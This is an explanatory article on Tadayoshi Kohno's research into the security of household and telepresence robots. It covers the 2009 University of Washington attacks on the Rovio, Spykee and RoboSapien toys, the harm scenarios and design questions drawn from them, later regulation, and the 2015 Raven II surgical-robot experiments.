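# Tadayoshi Kohno's work on the security and privacy of household and telepresence robots

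## The 2009 study: its question, its authors and its method

In 2009 five researchers at the University of Washington asked what a stranger could do by taking control of a household robot. Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) attacked three models then on sale and found ways for an outsider to watch and listen through two of them and drive those two around the house. They used the results to draw up a survey of possible harms and a set of questions for designers. They presented the paper, *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, that autumn at the International Conference on Ubiquitous Computing (UbiComp) in Orlando, and it is on pages 105 to 114 of the proceedings.

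Tamara Denning, the lead author, was then a doctoral student, as were Cynthia Matuszek and Karl Koscher. Joshua Smith worked at Intel Labs Seattle and held an affiliate post at the university. Tadayoshi Kohno was an assistant professor of computer science. The robot study was part of a line of research he had begun some years earlier.

### Kohno's research before and after the robots

Much of Kohno's best-known work consists of attacks on products that people already rely on. *Analysis of an electronic voting system* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) examined the source code of a voting machine with a significant share of the American market and showed that a voter with no inside help could cast unlimited votes without the terminal's software detecting it. In 2008 Kohno and researchers from two other institutions studied an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks a failing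 heart back into rhythm. Kohno (2017) said in *Experimental Computer Security Research*, a talk about his methods, that the team could use radio from about ten centimetres away to turn off the device's therapies or make it deliver a shock. The University of Washington reported that he hoped the study would be "a wake-up call for the industry".

Kohno's group next studied cars, working with a group at the University of California San Diego. Koscher, from the robot team, was first author of their 2010 paper. The researchers bought two 2009 sedans, one for each campus, and found that someone with access to a car's internal network could affect its engine and brakes. Needing that access weakened the argument, since an attacker who is already inside the car has simpler ways to do harm. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues conceded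 the objection and looked for ways in from outside. According to Kohno, the researchers telephoned a car, installed new software on it and began surveillance.

Kohno and colleagues had called the voting machine unsuitable for use in a general election. Kohno and his co-authors gave a milder message about the defibrillator, the robots and the cars. They told the public that owners had little to fear yet, but that later versions would be more capable and better connected, and that manufacturers should start work at once. The notice about the car study, UC San Diego's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), told drivers not to be "overly concerned" and also used the phrase "wake-up call".

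In August 2025 Kohno moved to Georgetown University, where he holds a chair in computer science, ethics and society. In an interview for Georgetown's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*, he said he aims to think "five, 10, 15 years into the future" and secure technologies before they become widespread. He added that if the research succeeds, the public will probably never hear about it. Success is therefore hard to measure, because when nobody attacks a technology, it is difficult to tell whether the warning worked or was unnecessary.

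Robots are a small part of Kohno's research. He lists eleven fields that he helped to found or joined early, including voting machines, cars and medical devices, but robot security is not among them. He places the study of toy robots under smart-home technology, alongside work on power lines and voice assistants.

### The basic terms

In the 2009 paper, a robot is a machine with sensors, mobility and actuators, the parts that act on the world, such as wheels or grippers. An oven with electronically controlled heating elements does not qualify. A household robot is designed and priced for the home. A telepresence robot has a camera, a microphone and a speaker that let a distant person see, hear and speak through it. For example, a parent away on business might drive one to a child's bedside to say goodnight.

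In *The Future of Household Robots*, the slides for a talk on the study, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) distinguished security from safety. A safe system behaves as intended despite accidental failures, and a secure one does so even when someone is trying to subvert it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is safe if it stops at the top of a staircase after one of its sensors fails, and secure if it also stays there when a neighbour tries to steer it over the edge. A manufacturer can test thoroughly for safety without ever considering security.

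Credentials are the username and password that a robot accepts as proof of who is connecting. The default account on one of the three robots had no password, and on another the password was "admin". Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Without it, a neighbour whose laptop picks up the household's wireless signal can read a password or watch the robot's video.

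Authentication means checking that a message or user comes from the claimed source. When a parent logs in from a hotel, the robot should check that the user is the parent, and the parent's computer should check that it has reached the robot. Without the second check, an attacker can relay the messages between the two and read or change them while the parent believes the connection is direct. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack. Encryption alone does not prevent it, because the parent may have agreed on the key with the attacker.

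### Choosing three robots to stand for later ones

Denning and colleagues wanted to learn about the robots of the next five to ten years, which they expected to be far more capable than anything they could buy. They chose current products with properties that future robots would probably share, attacked them, and used the results to reason about future robots. They described this approach as common in security research that opens up a new area, citing the voting and defibrillator studies among their examples.

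A researcher using this method can examine one device in depth or several more broadly. The defibrillator was new and technically difficult, so examining one was enough. The team examined several robots because it hoped to learn much from comparing them, but it studied each in less depth as a result. For instance, the researchers did not look for buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and may gain control of it. They argued that an attacker could already do a lot by exploiting simpler weaknesses.

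In 2008, shops sold robot vacuum cleaners, a robot lawn mower and several robotic toys. The team chose three of these machines that differed in their intended users, movement, grip, sensors and means of communication.

| | WowWee Rovio | Erector Spykee | WowWee RoboSapien V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Adults | Children | Children |
| Advertised price | $349.99 | $299.99 | About $250 |
| Introduced | Late 2008 | Late 2008 | 2005 |
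| Sensors | Camera and microphone, both streaming to the user | Camera and microphone, both streaming to the user | Several, including a camera for tracking objects that sends no pictures out |
| Physical abilities | Rolls; raises and lowers its camera | Rolls | Walks and grips |
| Means of control | Wi-Fi, through a web page | Wi-Fi, through a program on a computer | Infrared remote control |

WowWee marketed the Rovio as a mobile webcam and insisted that it was not a toy. Buyers could use it to monitor an empty house or check on elderly relatives. The Spykee, a "spy" robot from the makers of Erector construction sets, had similar equipment, but children were supposed to build it, configure it and connect it to the Internet themselves. A user could reach either robot through its own wireless network, through the household's network, or from elsewhere over the Internet. To allow access from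 elsewhere, the Rovio's owner had to adjust the home router, while the Spykee's owner could register the robot with spykeeworld.com, a website that connected the owner to the robot.

The RoboSapien V2 was a walking toy for children and hobbyists, and its predecessor had sold 1.5 million units in five months. Unlike the other two robots, the V2 could pick things up. It had no Internet connection, and its infrared remote, like a television's, worked only over short distances.

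The team bought one of each model in October 2008 and already had a second RoboSapien. The small number of units matters less than it would in a survey, because a flaw in one Rovio's software is very likely in every Rovio running the same version. But three models are too few to show how common such flaws were across the market. The researchers said they believed other robots offered a similar level of security, although they had not tested any.

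The selection has two gaps. It includes no chore robot, although the Roomba vacuum cleaner was probably the best-known household robot of the day. The paper also lists autonomy among the ways in which robots differ, but not among the properties that guided the choice. The RoboSapien could make some movements by itself, but all three machines mostly did what a person at the controls told them to do. The findings therefore extend much more readily to future robots that people steer from a distance than to robots that choose their own actions.

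### The case for acting early

Denning and colleagues explained why people should worry about toys by comparing two timelines from the history of computing. The first ran from the wartime Colossus and ENIAC (1946) through the home computers of the 1970s and 1980s to the web and Facebook. The second listed attacks: telephone "phreaking" in 1971, a group called the 414s that broke into 60 computer systems in 1982, the Brain virus in 1986, the Morris worm in 1988, and a growing number of botnets, phishing schemes and other attacks from 2000 onwards. They observed that attacks lag behind the technology and then become more frequent.

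A third timeline covered robots, from the founding of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1979 to Sony's robot dog AIBO and the Roomba. The team knew of no attacks on robots. If robots were to follow the same course as computers, 2009 fell in the period before attacks began. Designers could also build in protection more easily then than after millions of homes contained robots with serious flaws.

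The argument depends heavily on that "if". It assumes that capable robots will become common in homes, and it attributes the lack of attacks to the technology's youth. The lack of attacks could also mean that nobody had much to gain from hijacking a toy. Denning, Kohno and Levy (2013), in *Computer Security and the Modern Home*, later treated this point more carefully, splitting the risk from a household device into the feasibility of an attack, the device's attractiveness to an attacker, and the damage that would follow. Market share affects attractiveness, because a criminal who will take any victim does best with a product that many people own. So popularity may well bring attackers, as it did for computers, but they might ignore a robot that sells poorly, however badly its maker protects it.

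The team also did not estimate the length of the lag, which depends on the starting point. ENIAC preceded the 414s by 36 years, but the IBM Personal Computer preceded the Brain virus by only five. A robot maker in 2009 could have used either figure as a guide. The difference matters to a company with a limited budget, and *Computer Security and the Modern Home* acknowledges that budgets are limited and that extra security may make a product harder to use.

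Kohno later had some doubts about the study's timing. In his 2017 talk he said that security research is best done early in a technology's life, but beside the robot paper he noted "maybe too early" and added that follow-through is important. In the car studies, by contrast, the researchers notified the manufacturer and the government early and kept working with them, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, put $60 million into vehicle security.

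### "Evil people" and "evil robots"

In the university's press release, *Household robots do not protect users' security and privacy, researchers say* (2009), Kohno said that "bad people who can use robots to do bad things" were a greater and nearer risk than robots growing more intelligent and "turning evil", to which people had paid a lot of attention. The talk slides likewise describe "evil people doing bad things with robots" as the most likely near-term threat to security and privacy. They describe "evil robots" as a popular topic of science fiction and an unlikely near-term threat.

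The team's experiments could show that a person was able to take over a robot, but not how likely a robot was to turn on its owner. None of the three machines had software that could form a plan against anyone. Kohno's claim about the second risk was a judgement about how fast robots would advance, and he limited it to the near term without saying how many years he meant.

He told the trade magazine CIO that the team had been "shocked at how easy it was" to compromise some of the robots. Denning warned in the same article that a stranger could gain "mobile eyes and ears" in someone's home. She attributed part of the problem to how people saw robots, telling MSNBC that they may look like toys or appliances but are not. The university's computer science department repeated the remark in *What happens when good robots go "bad"?* (2009). Kohno wanted manufacturers to make security and privacy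 "one of the initial design goals" rather than wait to patch robots after someone had broken into them. The team advised owners to encrypt their home wireless network and disable Internet access to the robot's controls.

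## Attacks on the Rovio, the Spykee and the RoboSapien

### Finding a robot

An attacker must first learn that a house contains a robot. Denning and colleagues found this easy to do for the Rovio and the Spykee, both from the street and over the Internet.

By default, each robot used its own wireless network with a distinctive name, so a neighbour browsing nearby networks could tell that someone owned a Rovio or a Spykee. According to CIO, Kohno's team found that a nearby attacker could also connect to either robot quite easily.

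Moving the robot onto the household's Wi-Fi removed the telltale network name, but the robot's hardware address could still help identify it. The first part of a hardware address identifies the company that made the networking component, which was CyberTAN for the Rovio and WaveStorm for the Spykee. Wi-Fi encryption does not hide these addresses, whether it uses WEP or its successors WPA and WPA2. The address is weaker evidence than the network name, since a component maker may supply many different products.

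An attacker on the Internet could detect a Rovio or a Spykee by sending a message to the house and checking the reply. The Rovio returned a recognisable web page, and the Spykee responded to remote-control requests in a recognisable way. A Spykee registered with the manufacturer's website also sent it regular messages that identified the robot to anyone able to intercept them. The Rovio's control page always had the same title, so the researchers expected that people would eventually find Rovios with an ordinary search engine, as they already could with webcams, but they did not test this.

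### Watching through the Rovio

When a user logged in to the Rovio, the browser sent the username and password in base-64, a way of writing data in ordinary letters and digits. Anyone can decode base-64 without a key, so a person who intercepted the login could read the password.

The robot also sent its pictures and sound unencrypted. The researchers recorded the wireless traffic with Wireshark, a program for capturing network messages, then reassembled the video and watched it in an ordinary media player. The login and the video were unencrypted however the user connected, including remotely over the Internet.

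An attacker who could reach the Rovio could watch its stream without intercepting anything. The stream had its own address, and the robot sent it to anyone who requested that address, even after the owner had set a password. The password protected the web page with the controls but not the stream. This is arguably the most serious flaw the team found, because it also affected careful owners, who had good reason to believe that setting a password kept others from watching.

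People in the room were unlikely to notice when someone logged on to the Rovio, because it made no sound and gave only a slight visual sign. It could transmit while in its charging dock. Its motors were noisy, so a spy who wanted to stay hidden would have done best not to move it.

Driving the Rovio required valid credentials, and the researchers found no way around this. But the default account had no password, so an attacker could simply log in if the owner had never set one. If the owner had set a password, the attacker could capture it at the next login.

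### Getting between the Spykee and its user

At home, the Spykee was about as exposed as the Rovio. Its control program sent the username and password as plain text, and the robot sent its video unencrypted.

A parent who connected from elsewhere had more protection. The owner had to replace the default password before reaching the robot through the manufacturer's website, and the program and the robot encrypted their messages. The program and the robot agreed on a key using the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret even if others can read everything they send.

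In *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, Young works through the method with small numbers. Both sides openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. Suppose the parent's program then chooses 6 as its secret. It raises 5 to the 6th power, which is 15,625, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The robot chooses 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder when divided by 23. Both get 2, their shared key, because the order of the two powers makes no difference.

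An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither of the secrets. With numbers this small, she could try every possibility. Young says that with a prime of about 300 digits and secrets of at least 100 digits each, finding the key by the best known methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

The exchange works well against someone who only listens, but without authentication it is open to a man-in-the-middle attack. Suppose an attacker can intercept the messages and chooses 13 as her secret. She computes the remainder of 5¹³ divided by 23, which is 21. She then blocks the 8 and the 19 and sends 21 to both sides instead.

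| | No attacker | Attacker with secret 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's program receives | 19 | 21 |
| Robot receives | 8 | 21 |
| Key computed by the parent's program | 19⁶ → 2 | 21⁶ → 18 |
| Key computed by the robot | 8¹⁵ → 2 | 21¹⁵ → 7 |
| Keys computed by the attacker | None | 8¹³ → 18 and 19¹³ → 7 |

(The arrow means "take the remainder after dividing by 23".)

The attacker now shares the key 18 with the parent and the key 7 with the robot. When the parent sends a command, the attacker decrypts it with 18, reads or changes it, encrypts it again with 7 and passes it on. She does the same with the robot's video, decrypting it with 7 and encrypting it again with 18.

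The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* gives a similar example from chess. A novice plays two grandmasters at once by correspondence, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, but the novice gets the credit. The same book explains that asking for a password does not expose the deception, because the attacker relays the request and then the answer. Each side can prevent the attack by adding a digital signature to the numbers it exchanges, which the other side can check and an attacker cannot forge. The Spykee's exchange had no authentication.

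Denning and colleagues confirmed the flaw by experiment. They ran the Spykee program on one computer and had it connect to a second, which acted as the attacker. The second computer opened its own connection to the robot and carried out a key exchange with each side. The team recovered the session's video and audio, along with enough of the login details to start a new session later. One successful interception would therefore let an attacker drive the robot whenever it was reachable.

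The researchers simplified one step by entering the attacking computer's address in the Spykee program. A real attacker would first have needed to divert the parent's connection, perhaps by controlling the Wi-Fi in a hotel. This extra step made a remote attack on the Spykee harder than one on the Rovio, and the team found no way to watch or drive a Spykee without valid credentials.

The Spykee also gave people nearby more warning. It sent no video from its charging dock, and it chimed when someone logged on or when it left the dock. But an attacker could turn down the speaker immediately after logging on, and a family might easily miss a chime in another room.

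### Copying a key with two robots

The RoboSapien V2 accepted infrared commands from any remote control of the right model, so anyone who could see the robot could operate it. But infrared light does not pass through walls, and the robot sent out no pictures to show an attacker outside the house what it was doing. The researchers could not carry out any meaningful attack with the RoboSapien alone.

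The team measured what the RoboSapien could do physically. It could reach the floor and objects up to about 50 centimetres above it, including coffee tables and electrical sockets. It could grasp things between roughly 1.5 and 7.5 centimetres across and lift 250 grams. Fine control was difficult, and lifting something usually took several attempts. The team got it to pick up a set of keys but could not get it to light a match. It could grip a door knob, but too weakly to open the door.

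Denning and colleagues paired the RoboSapien with the Rovio so that an attacker could see what the RoboSapien was doing. This was a multi-robot attack, which combines the abilities of two or more robots to do something none of them could do alone. Their aim was to photograph a house key clearly enough to copy it.

The set-up needed a Rovio under the attacker's control, an unmodified RoboSapien, a RoboSapien remote and an infrared repeater. The repeater carries the remote's signal by radio and turns it back into infrared, so the person with the remote can be out of sight. The researchers placed the repeater in a clear line to the RoboSapien and positioned the Rovio to view the RoboSapien and its surroundings. Watching through the Rovio, they steered the RoboSapien to the keys and had it pick them up and hold them in front of the Rovio's camera.

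A photograph can be enough to copy a key because the depths of the key's cuts form a short numeric code. UC San Diego's *Keys Can be Copied From Afar, Jacobs School Computer Scientists Show* (2008) explains that the most common American house keys have five or six evenly spaced cuts, and that anyone who knows the code and the type of key can make a duplicate.

In *Reconsidering Physical Key Secrecy*, Laxton, Wang and Savage (2008) tested software that works out this code from a picture. The user marks some points on the image, and the program corrects for the camera's angle and measures each cut. In one test, they used a two-megapixel phone to photograph ten keys from each of two popular brands, Kwikset and Schlage, from about 15 centimetres away. The program's first answer was right for eight of the Kwikset keys and four of the Schlage keys. It found the right code for all twenty within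 four guesses, so a burglar might have to cut four keys to be sure of having one that worked.

The team at Washington showed that two robots could work together to present keys to a camera, but they did not use the San Diego method to make a key. It is uncertain whether the Rovio's pictures were good enough for this. PC Perspective (2010) gives the camera's resolution as 640 by 480 pixels, which is less than a sixth of the pixels in the phone pictures. Neighbouring cut depths can differ by as little as 0.3 millimetres. If a key 55 millimetres long filled the whole width of the Rovio's picture, that difference would cover between three and four pixels. This might be enough in a sharp image, but probably not in a blurred one or from further away. However, the attacker would have had video, and Laxton and colleagues suggested that combining several frames could make a key easier to read.

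The repeater is a bigger practical difficulty because somebody has to put it in the room beforehand, and a visitor who can do that can usually photograph the keys with a phone. Denning and colleagues noted that the attack would be more flexible if the attacker could take over something already in the house, such as a computer with an infrared port or a universal remote with Wi-Fi. They thought this was possible but did not try it. In their talk, they called the arrangement a "toy example".

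Its purpose was to show a problem with judging robots one at a time. A manufacturer assessing the RoboSapien by itself could reasonably have decided not to check who was sending commands, since anyone using the remote would be standing in the room. That reasoning fails once another robot in the room has a camera that a stranger can use. The manufacturer cannot know which other devices a customer will buy, and the customer is unlikely to think about the combination.

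The experiment depended on the attacker controlling the Rovio, so a properly protected Rovio would have stopped it. A RoboSapien that accepted commands only from its owner's remote would also have stopped it. The danger comes from a device that is left unprotected because it is harmless by itself.

### Would a secure home network have been enough?

In the press release *Household robots do not protect users' security and privacy, researchers say*, Denning described the attacks as "very simple", which could suggest that households were responsible for the flaws. Denning and colleagues largely conceded this in the paper, writing that most of the weaknesses no longer matter if the robot connects to a secure wireless network at home.

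They first replied that one cannot count on an encrypted wireless network, because it depends on ordinary people setting up encryption correctly and keeping it that way. An attacker driving through the neighbourhood may give up on a protected network, but a neighbour can spend weeks trying to break in. Researchers had already shown how to crack WEP, and an attacker could guess a weak WPA password by trying many possibilities.

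The Rovio supports this reply particularly well. The Spykee could use WPA, but the Rovio as the team bought it could use only WEP. In the Rovio's manual, WowWee told owners whose routers had a WPA password to change it to a WEP one. A family using WPA would have had to weaken the network's security for every computer in the house to use the robot. WowWee later released an update that apparently added WPA, but the researchers did not install it, and owners had to know to look for it.

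The second reply was that a robot on a secure network might still have flaws that the team had not tried to exploit, such as buffer overflows. Experience with other computers suggested that such flaws are very hard to eliminate. This reply is weaker as evidence because nobody had yet found these flaws in the robots, but it gives a good reason not to treat the list of known flaws as complete.

Wi-Fi encryption protects messages only between the robot and the router. When a parent connects from a hotel, the messages also cross the hotel's network and the Internet, where an attacker could read the Rovio's password and video and intercept the Spykee's key exchange. Wi-Fi encryption also does not stop a stranger on the Internet from requesting the Rovio's stream if the router lets the request through. A secure home network would have kept out most neighbours, but owners who used these robots as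 advertised, to see their homes from far away, needed protection in the robots themselves.

### Dowling's earlier warning about the Rovio

A slide for the team's talk, dated November 2009, includes the line "No attacks on robot security yet". The Rovio's open stream had already been public knowledge since 14 January 2009, when Brian Dowling of Simplicity Communications described it on Bugtraq, a mailing list for reports of security flaws.

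The slide may still have been correct, since Dowling reported a weakness rather than an actual attack. But a lack of known attacks means little for a robot that gives almost no sign when a stranger is watching. Dowling's message also shows that people outside universities were already looking for flaws in household robots and publishing them.

Dowling (2009), in *WowWee Rovio*, gave the same address for the stream as the Washington paper and agreed that the flaw did not appear to let an intruder drive the robot. He also listed problems that the paper does not mention. A stranger could play sound through the Rovio's speaker, get a list of nearby Wi-Fi networks, and open the page for installing new software, all without a password. Dowling did not try to upload anything, but if the page worked, an attacker might have been able to replace the robot's software and bypass the password.

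The two accounts differ on how a Rovio came to be reachable from the Internet. Home routers normally block connections from outside. According to Denning and colleagues, the router had to be set up to let them through to the robot, which suggests that the owner chose to do so. Dowling wrote that the Rovio tried to set this up itself by default, using UPnP, which lets devices change a router's settings automatically. Since the default account had no password, an owner who just plugged in the robot might have given anyone on the Internet access to its camera.

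WowWee's manuals fit both accounts. One has sections on automatic set-up, turning UPnP off and manual set-up for advanced users. In another, WowWee told owners that they would need to change the router's settings themselves. Most likely, the automatic method worked with only some routers, or WowWee changed the software between versions. Either way, the paper probably understates how exposed some households were. Dowling wanted WowWee to keep the connection closed by default and open it only after owners had read about the risks and agreed.

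Before publishing, Dowling wrote to WowWee's support department on 6 January and again the next day, asking only for confirmation that his message had arrived. He received an automated reply on 8 January. He published six days later, citing the lack of a proper response and his concern for owners who did not know that strangers could watch them. WowWee had had very little time to repair the product, though enough to reply to him. Dowling added that he hoped the company would set up a proper way to receive such reports as it made more networked devices.

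## What a hijacked robot could do to people: home scenarios and a surgical robot

After taking over the Rovio and the Spykee, Denning and colleagues listed ways an attacker could use such robots to hurt the people around them. They did not carry out these attacks, as they noted on a slide for their talk, where they also wrote that "many risks today are minor". In the paper, however, they called many of the implications serious even for the robots of 2009. They probably had different attacks in mind. Spying was already practical with the flaws they had found, but most of the physical harm needed a stronger robot.

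### Harm in the home

People who bought the Rovio to guard an empty house had reason to leave it on all the time. An attacker could use it to overhear private conversations, find out whether anyone was home or take compromising photographs. With the Spykee, an attacker could watch a child in her bedroom. Parents already knew of similar problems with "nanny cams", but the Spykee could move around, and its makers expected children to manage it themselves.

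Neither robot was strong enough to knock something off a table, but either could push a fragile object down a flight of stairs or go down the stairs itself, which the team called "robot suicide". The RoboSapien could also hide things or drop them in the toilet. Earlier research had found that Roomba owners worried about breakages, but owners of a robot that moves only on command may take fewer precautions because they do not expect it to move by itself. With a stronger robot, damage to property could also lead to injury. For example, if the robot tipped a bowl of grapes off a coffee table, a toddler could choke on them.

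WowWee suggested using the Rovio to visit elderly relatives. An attacker could drive it under the feet of someone unsteady, who might not hear it coming. The attacker could also confuse a person with dementia by playing voices through its speaker or moving objects around.

The team described its psychological scenarios as more speculative. People can become attached to robots, and "the mean kid down the block" might use a child's attachment to hurt her. An attacker could frighten a child through the Spykee's speaker, or use a robot to arrange objects on the floor into a threatening symbol or to chase the family dog all day while the owner is out.

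Few of these attacks would earn anyone money. In the talk, Denning and colleagues listed pranksters and acquaintances among the possible attackers, along with identity thieves, competitors and terrorists. They pointed to incidents in November 2007 and March 2008 in which people had used computers to cause physical harm. They quoted a comment blaming "very immature people delighting in their attempts to cause people misery". This partly answers the objection that nobody had much to gain from hijacking a toy, but it does not show how often anyone would do it. The team did not estimate how likely any scenario was or test whether a Rovio could trip a person.

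### Why a home is hard to protect

Denning and colleagues drew on a 2001 observation by the researchers Edwards and Grinter that homes were becoming "accidentally" smart, with no trained administrator. A company usually employs someone to manage its computers, but in a home with a Spykee robot, the job might fall to an eight-year-old.

Adults were not necessarily better prepared. Most people roughly understand the dangers of a toaster or an oven, but they had nothing familiar to compare a networked robot with. Designers could make the robot fit what people already believed, make it intuitive enough for people to form correct beliefs quickly, or include a short training course. The researchers had limited hopes for training, which had produced mixed results with other security technology.

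A robot also affects those who never chose to have it, such as guests, infants and pets. The team called them indirect stakeholders. A guest does not know the robot's settings and cannot change its password. In a busy household, if an attacker moves the robot, people may assume that somebody else in the home left it there.

It is hard to design an alert that protects everyone in a home. The Rovio made no sound when someone logged on. A chime would have been an obvious improvement, but a person with impaired hearing might miss it, and WowWee expected owners to use the robot to visit elderly relatives, among others. A brighter light would help a person with impaired hearing only if they were looking at the robot, and an infant would understand neither signal. Denning and colleagues concluded that manufacturers must either design for all these people or tell buyers clearly that the robot is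 not safe and secure in every home. Printing a warning on the box costs less than designing for everyone, but guests will never see it.

In their talk, the researchers advised owners to keep robots out of private spaces. That is hard to do with the Spykee, whose selling points included saying goodnight to a child from far away. The advice also works less well for a robot than for a fixed camera. Finnicum and King point out in *Building Secure Robot Applications* that a robot can move from a workshop to a children's playroom, or go wherever it needs to be to overhear its owner. Closing the door is therefore safer than relying on the robot to stay where someone parked it.

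### Fourteen questions for designers

Denning and colleagues turned these concerns into 14 questions for people who design or study household robots. Nine concern the robot and its setting.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What is the robot for? | Its purpose largely determines its abilities, its surroundings and the people it meets |
| How mobile is it? | It may reach things that nobody protected from it, or bring together things that people keep apart, such as embers and curtains |
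| What actuators does it have? | They determine what it can move, open or throw |
| What sensors does it have? | They determine what private information it can collect |
| How does it communicate? | Other devices may be able to control it, and it may be able to control them |
| Who will use it? | Inexperienced users may choose insecure settings, and some users cannot react quickly to danger |
| Where will it work? | A kitchen may contain knives, and a bedroom is private |
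| Which other people and animals will be there? | They need protection too, and a pet's reaction may create a new hazard |
| How does the maker develop it? | The maker may overlook security, use unchecked parts from other companies or release an update that disables a protection |

The other five questions concern harm. The researchers did not go through them for each robot, but their findings and scenarios answer them for the Rovio.

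| Could an attacker use the robot to harm... | Answer for the Rovio |
|---|---|
| Privacy? | Yes. Anyone who could reach its video stream could watch without a password, and an attacker with the password could drive it from room to room |
| Property or the security of the building? | Slightly. It could push light objects, but it had no gripper with which to open a door or window for a burglar |
| Physical safety? | Possibly, by tripping someone |
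| Psychological well-being? | Possibly, by confusing a person with dementia or frightening a child |
| Anything else, in combination with other devices? | Yes. The team used its camera to steer the RoboSapien and view a set of keys |

The question about physical safety also covers harm from a robot that fails to do something essential, such as dispensing medication. If a family relied on a Rovio to check on an elderly parent, an attacker could endanger the parent just by disconnecting the robot, because a fall might go unnoticed.

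These questions direct a designer's attention to people and rooms that an ordinary software review might miss. But a designer who answers "yes" or "possibly" to all five gets little help deciding which problem to fix first, because the list has no scale for likelihood or severity. Denning, Kohno and Levy partly filled this gap in 2013 with their three-part breakdown of risk.

### Ratings and law

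Buyers would find such an assessment even harder than designers would. Denning and colleagues therefore proposed that an independent organisation grade robots for security, particularly robots that children were likely to encounter, much as the American magazine Consumer Reports rated cars for safety. They also suggested legal oversight of the security and privacy of robots and similar household devices, which could keep high-risk products out of homes if governments did it well.

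Both ideas have advanced since then, but slowly. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security standards for hardware and software, and its product rules apply in full from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this duty covers older products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. It would probably not have applied to Dowling's message about the Rovio, since he reported a weakness, not an attack. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected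 consumer products. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027, although the FCC has yet to settle the security requirements and tests. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on home cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

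### The Raven II experiments

Kohno later helped measure physical effects that were only hypothetical in the 2009 study. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot that a person operates remotely. The surgeon's console sends movement commands over a network, and the robot sends back video and touch feedback. Researchers at 12 universities used the Raven II. In an earlier experiment, researchers controlled a Raven in the Mojave desert through the Internet and a wireless link carried by an unmanned aircraft.

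Engineers hoped to use such robots in disaster areas and on battlefields, where they would depend on public or improvised networks. The team therefore concentrated on the connection between surgeon and robot. It divided attacks on this connection into three classes:

- In *intention modification*, the attacker changes or delays the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot.
- In *intention manipulation*, the attacker alters what the robot sends back. The surgeon then makes reasonable decisions from false information and may injure the patient.
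- In *hijacking*, the attacker makes the robot ignore the surgeon and follow other commands.

The researchers expected false feedback to be harder to produce, because the robot sends so much data, but also harder to detect. It could complicate a malpractice case, since a court might have to decide whether the surgeon should have noticed it. The researchers' experiments covered modification and hijacking, but they reported no test with falsified video or touch.

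Twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, performed a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons, in which the operator uses the robot's graspers to move rubber blocks between pegs. The full exercise has six blocks, which the operator passes from one hand to the other in mid-air and later moves back. The students moved three blocks in one direction with whichever grasper they liked. To justify using students, the researchers cited an earlier finding that surgeons and other people perform similarly on simple robotic tasks once proficient. That may hold for moving blocks, but it is weak evidence of how a surgeon would cope with an attack during an operation.

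### Delayed, lost and altered commands

In the delay tests, the attacking computer held back both the commands and the robot's feedback by a fraction of a second. The researchers published completion times for three students.

| Delay | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 33 s | 65 s |
| 100 ms, normally distributed | 100 s | 100 s | 137 s |
| 0–200 ms, normally distributed | 118 s | 72 s | 292 s |
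| 100–250 ms, normally distributed | 520 s | 87 s | 555 s |
| 100–500 ms, uniformly distributed | 361 s | 154 s | 350 s |
| 400–600 ms, uniformly distributed | 248 s | 620 s | 261 s |
| 300–700 ms, uniformly distributed | 632 s | 745 s | 229 s |

Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at about five times, but the times in the table average 310 seconds with the delay and 46 without, a slowdown of nearly seven times. Every delayed attempt took at least twice as long as the same student's attempt without delay, so the effect is clear even with only three students.

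The ranking of the delays is much less certain. The researchers thought the normally distributed delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds had the worst effect. But student B finished that test in 87 seconds, and the average time was longer with uniform delays of 300 to 700 milliseconds. Ten students also rated each task's difficulty. Their ratings differed between tasks with and without delay, but did not differ reliably between kinds of delay.

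The robot tolerated lost commands surprisingly well. It still worked when the attacker discarded 55% or more of the packets, the small messages that carry the commands, but grasping became difficult. At 90%, it was almost unusable, especially for small, precise movements.

The team then changed the contents of the commands. Altering one packet that told a grasper to open or close could seriously disrupt the task. Small changes to an arm's position were the hardest to notice. Of the five students whose ratings the team reported, four appeared to notice the attacks, and all five finished. They adapted within about a second and a half, even when the attacker inverted the arms' movements. Random combinations of changes still made people drop blocks or move the arms out of bounds. Dropping a block does no harm, and the students knew that an attack might happen, which a surgeon normally would not.

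### Taking over with one packet

Hijacking required less interference with the network because the attacker only had to read the surgeon's packets and send additional ones, without blocking any.

Each packet carried a sequence number, which the robot used to tell new commands from late ones. It ignored any packet numbered lower than the last one it had accepted. If the numbers jumped forward by less than 1,000, about one second's worth of commands, the robot treated the gap as ordinary packet loss and carried on.

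Suppose the surgeon's latest packet is number 5,000. The attacker reads it and sends a packet numbered 5,600. The robot accepts the new packet and then discards the surgeon's 5,001 and 5,002 as out of date. The attacker stays in control by continuing to send packets with higher numbers than the surgeon's.

The trick worked because the robot accepted valid packets from any source. Bonaci and colleagues called this "almost certainly a development oversight" and easy to fix. The Raven II was a research platform, so surgical robots in hospitals may not have had the same flaw.

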